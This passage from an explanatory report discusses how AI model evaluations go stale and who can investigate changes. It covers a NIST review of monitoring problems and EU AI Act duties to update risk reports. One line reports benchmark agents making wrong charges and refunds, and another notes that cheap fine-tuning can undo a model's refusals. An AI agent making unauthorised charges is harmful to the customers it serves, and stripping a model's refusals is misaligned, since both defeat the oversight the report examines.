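The best choice is probably to reduce the weight of old results by default and drop them when new ones clearly conflict with them. Testers should treat bad results differently from clean ones. If a model once helped with a weapon, for example, the tester should assume it still would, however old the finding is, until a new test gives good evidence that it wouldn't.

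### Who can investigate

A provider can carry out every step, because it holds the old weights, the traffic logs and the record of changes. A company that builds on a provider's model has its own logs and system prompt, but it can't see what the provider changed. Outside evaluators can re-score their stored answers and rerun their prompts. They can use a pinned model version only while the provider offers it, and they usually can't turn off product changes.

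Outsiders could do more if providers published transcripts. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes an audit of complete transcripts from a customer service benchmark. The audit found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, which final scores would not have shown. The benchmark's answer key also contained errors that made agents look overconfident.

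Even inside companies, the necessary records are often incomplete. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST's report AI 800-4, collects such difficulties. It is based on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in spring 2025, with 33, 26 and 157 attendees from government, industry, universities and civil society. Two reviewers sorted the statements by theme. This method shows which problems practitioners worry about, but not how common or serious they are.

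Three of the problems bear directly on the steps above:

- Drift detection. Attendees asked how to tell when a model has become stale, and wanted thresholds that would trigger a review.
- Fragmented logs. When a system runs on many machines, it is hard to put together a complete record of what happened. Developers and hosts each see only part of the system, and privacy law can prevent them from sharing logs.
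- Missing ground truth. Correct labels for real use often arrive late, cost a lot or don't exist, so a tester may have nothing reliable to check a grader against.

One attendee said the plan for responding to a detected anomaly was unclear. Rao and colleagues also list an open question about what should trigger a new evaluation, but don't try to answer it.

### What EU rules require after a change

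The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, by default those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, to assess and reduce systemic risks. These are large-scale risks such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. Providers can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply. Those who sign it agree to give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why each model's risks are acceptable.

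Signatories must update this report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that a change has "materially undermined" that explanation. The examples include:

- material changes in what the model can do or tends to do, for instance after further training or access to new tools
- material changes in how people use the model or build it into products
- serious incidents or near misses, including those of similar models
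- developments that cast doubt on the earlier tests.

If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. If the change wasn't deliberate, it has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months unless an exception applies, for example because the model's capabilities and tendencies haven't changed. It doesn't have to repeat parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. In effect, the provider keeps old results until there is a reason to doubt them, and also reviews them regularly.

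The code doesn't define "material" or set a numerical threshold for it, but it requires the provider to list in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its explanation would no longer hold. A provider could use that list to set a margin for each dangerous behaviour, which would make the duty much easier to check. Without these margins, a provider that runs small tests can honestly report that it found no material change. Many of the changes that worry testers also fall outside these duties, because a harmful answer about medication, for example, is rarely a systemic risk.

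The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are non-binding, treat an updated model as the same model. They count everything the provider does after the start of the main training run as part of its lifecycle, and the duty to assess risks continues throughout.

A different test applies when another company modifies the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that company takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that this threshold is an indicator of a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It is a poor indicator of a change in safety, because training that undoes a model's refusals takes far less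 compute than the threshold, and a new system prompt requires no training at all.

The European Commission began enforcing AI Act rules on 2 August 2026, as it announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. A law passed that summer postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, but the National Law Review notes that it left those for general-purpose models on schedule.

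The code gives outsiders some of the access they need to investigate a change. Signatories must offer enough independent evaluators free access to the riskiest versions on the market, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. They don't have to give access to traffic logs or withdrawn versions. Their report to the AI Office must contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The office can ask for more, and would need many more to check whether a grader had changed.
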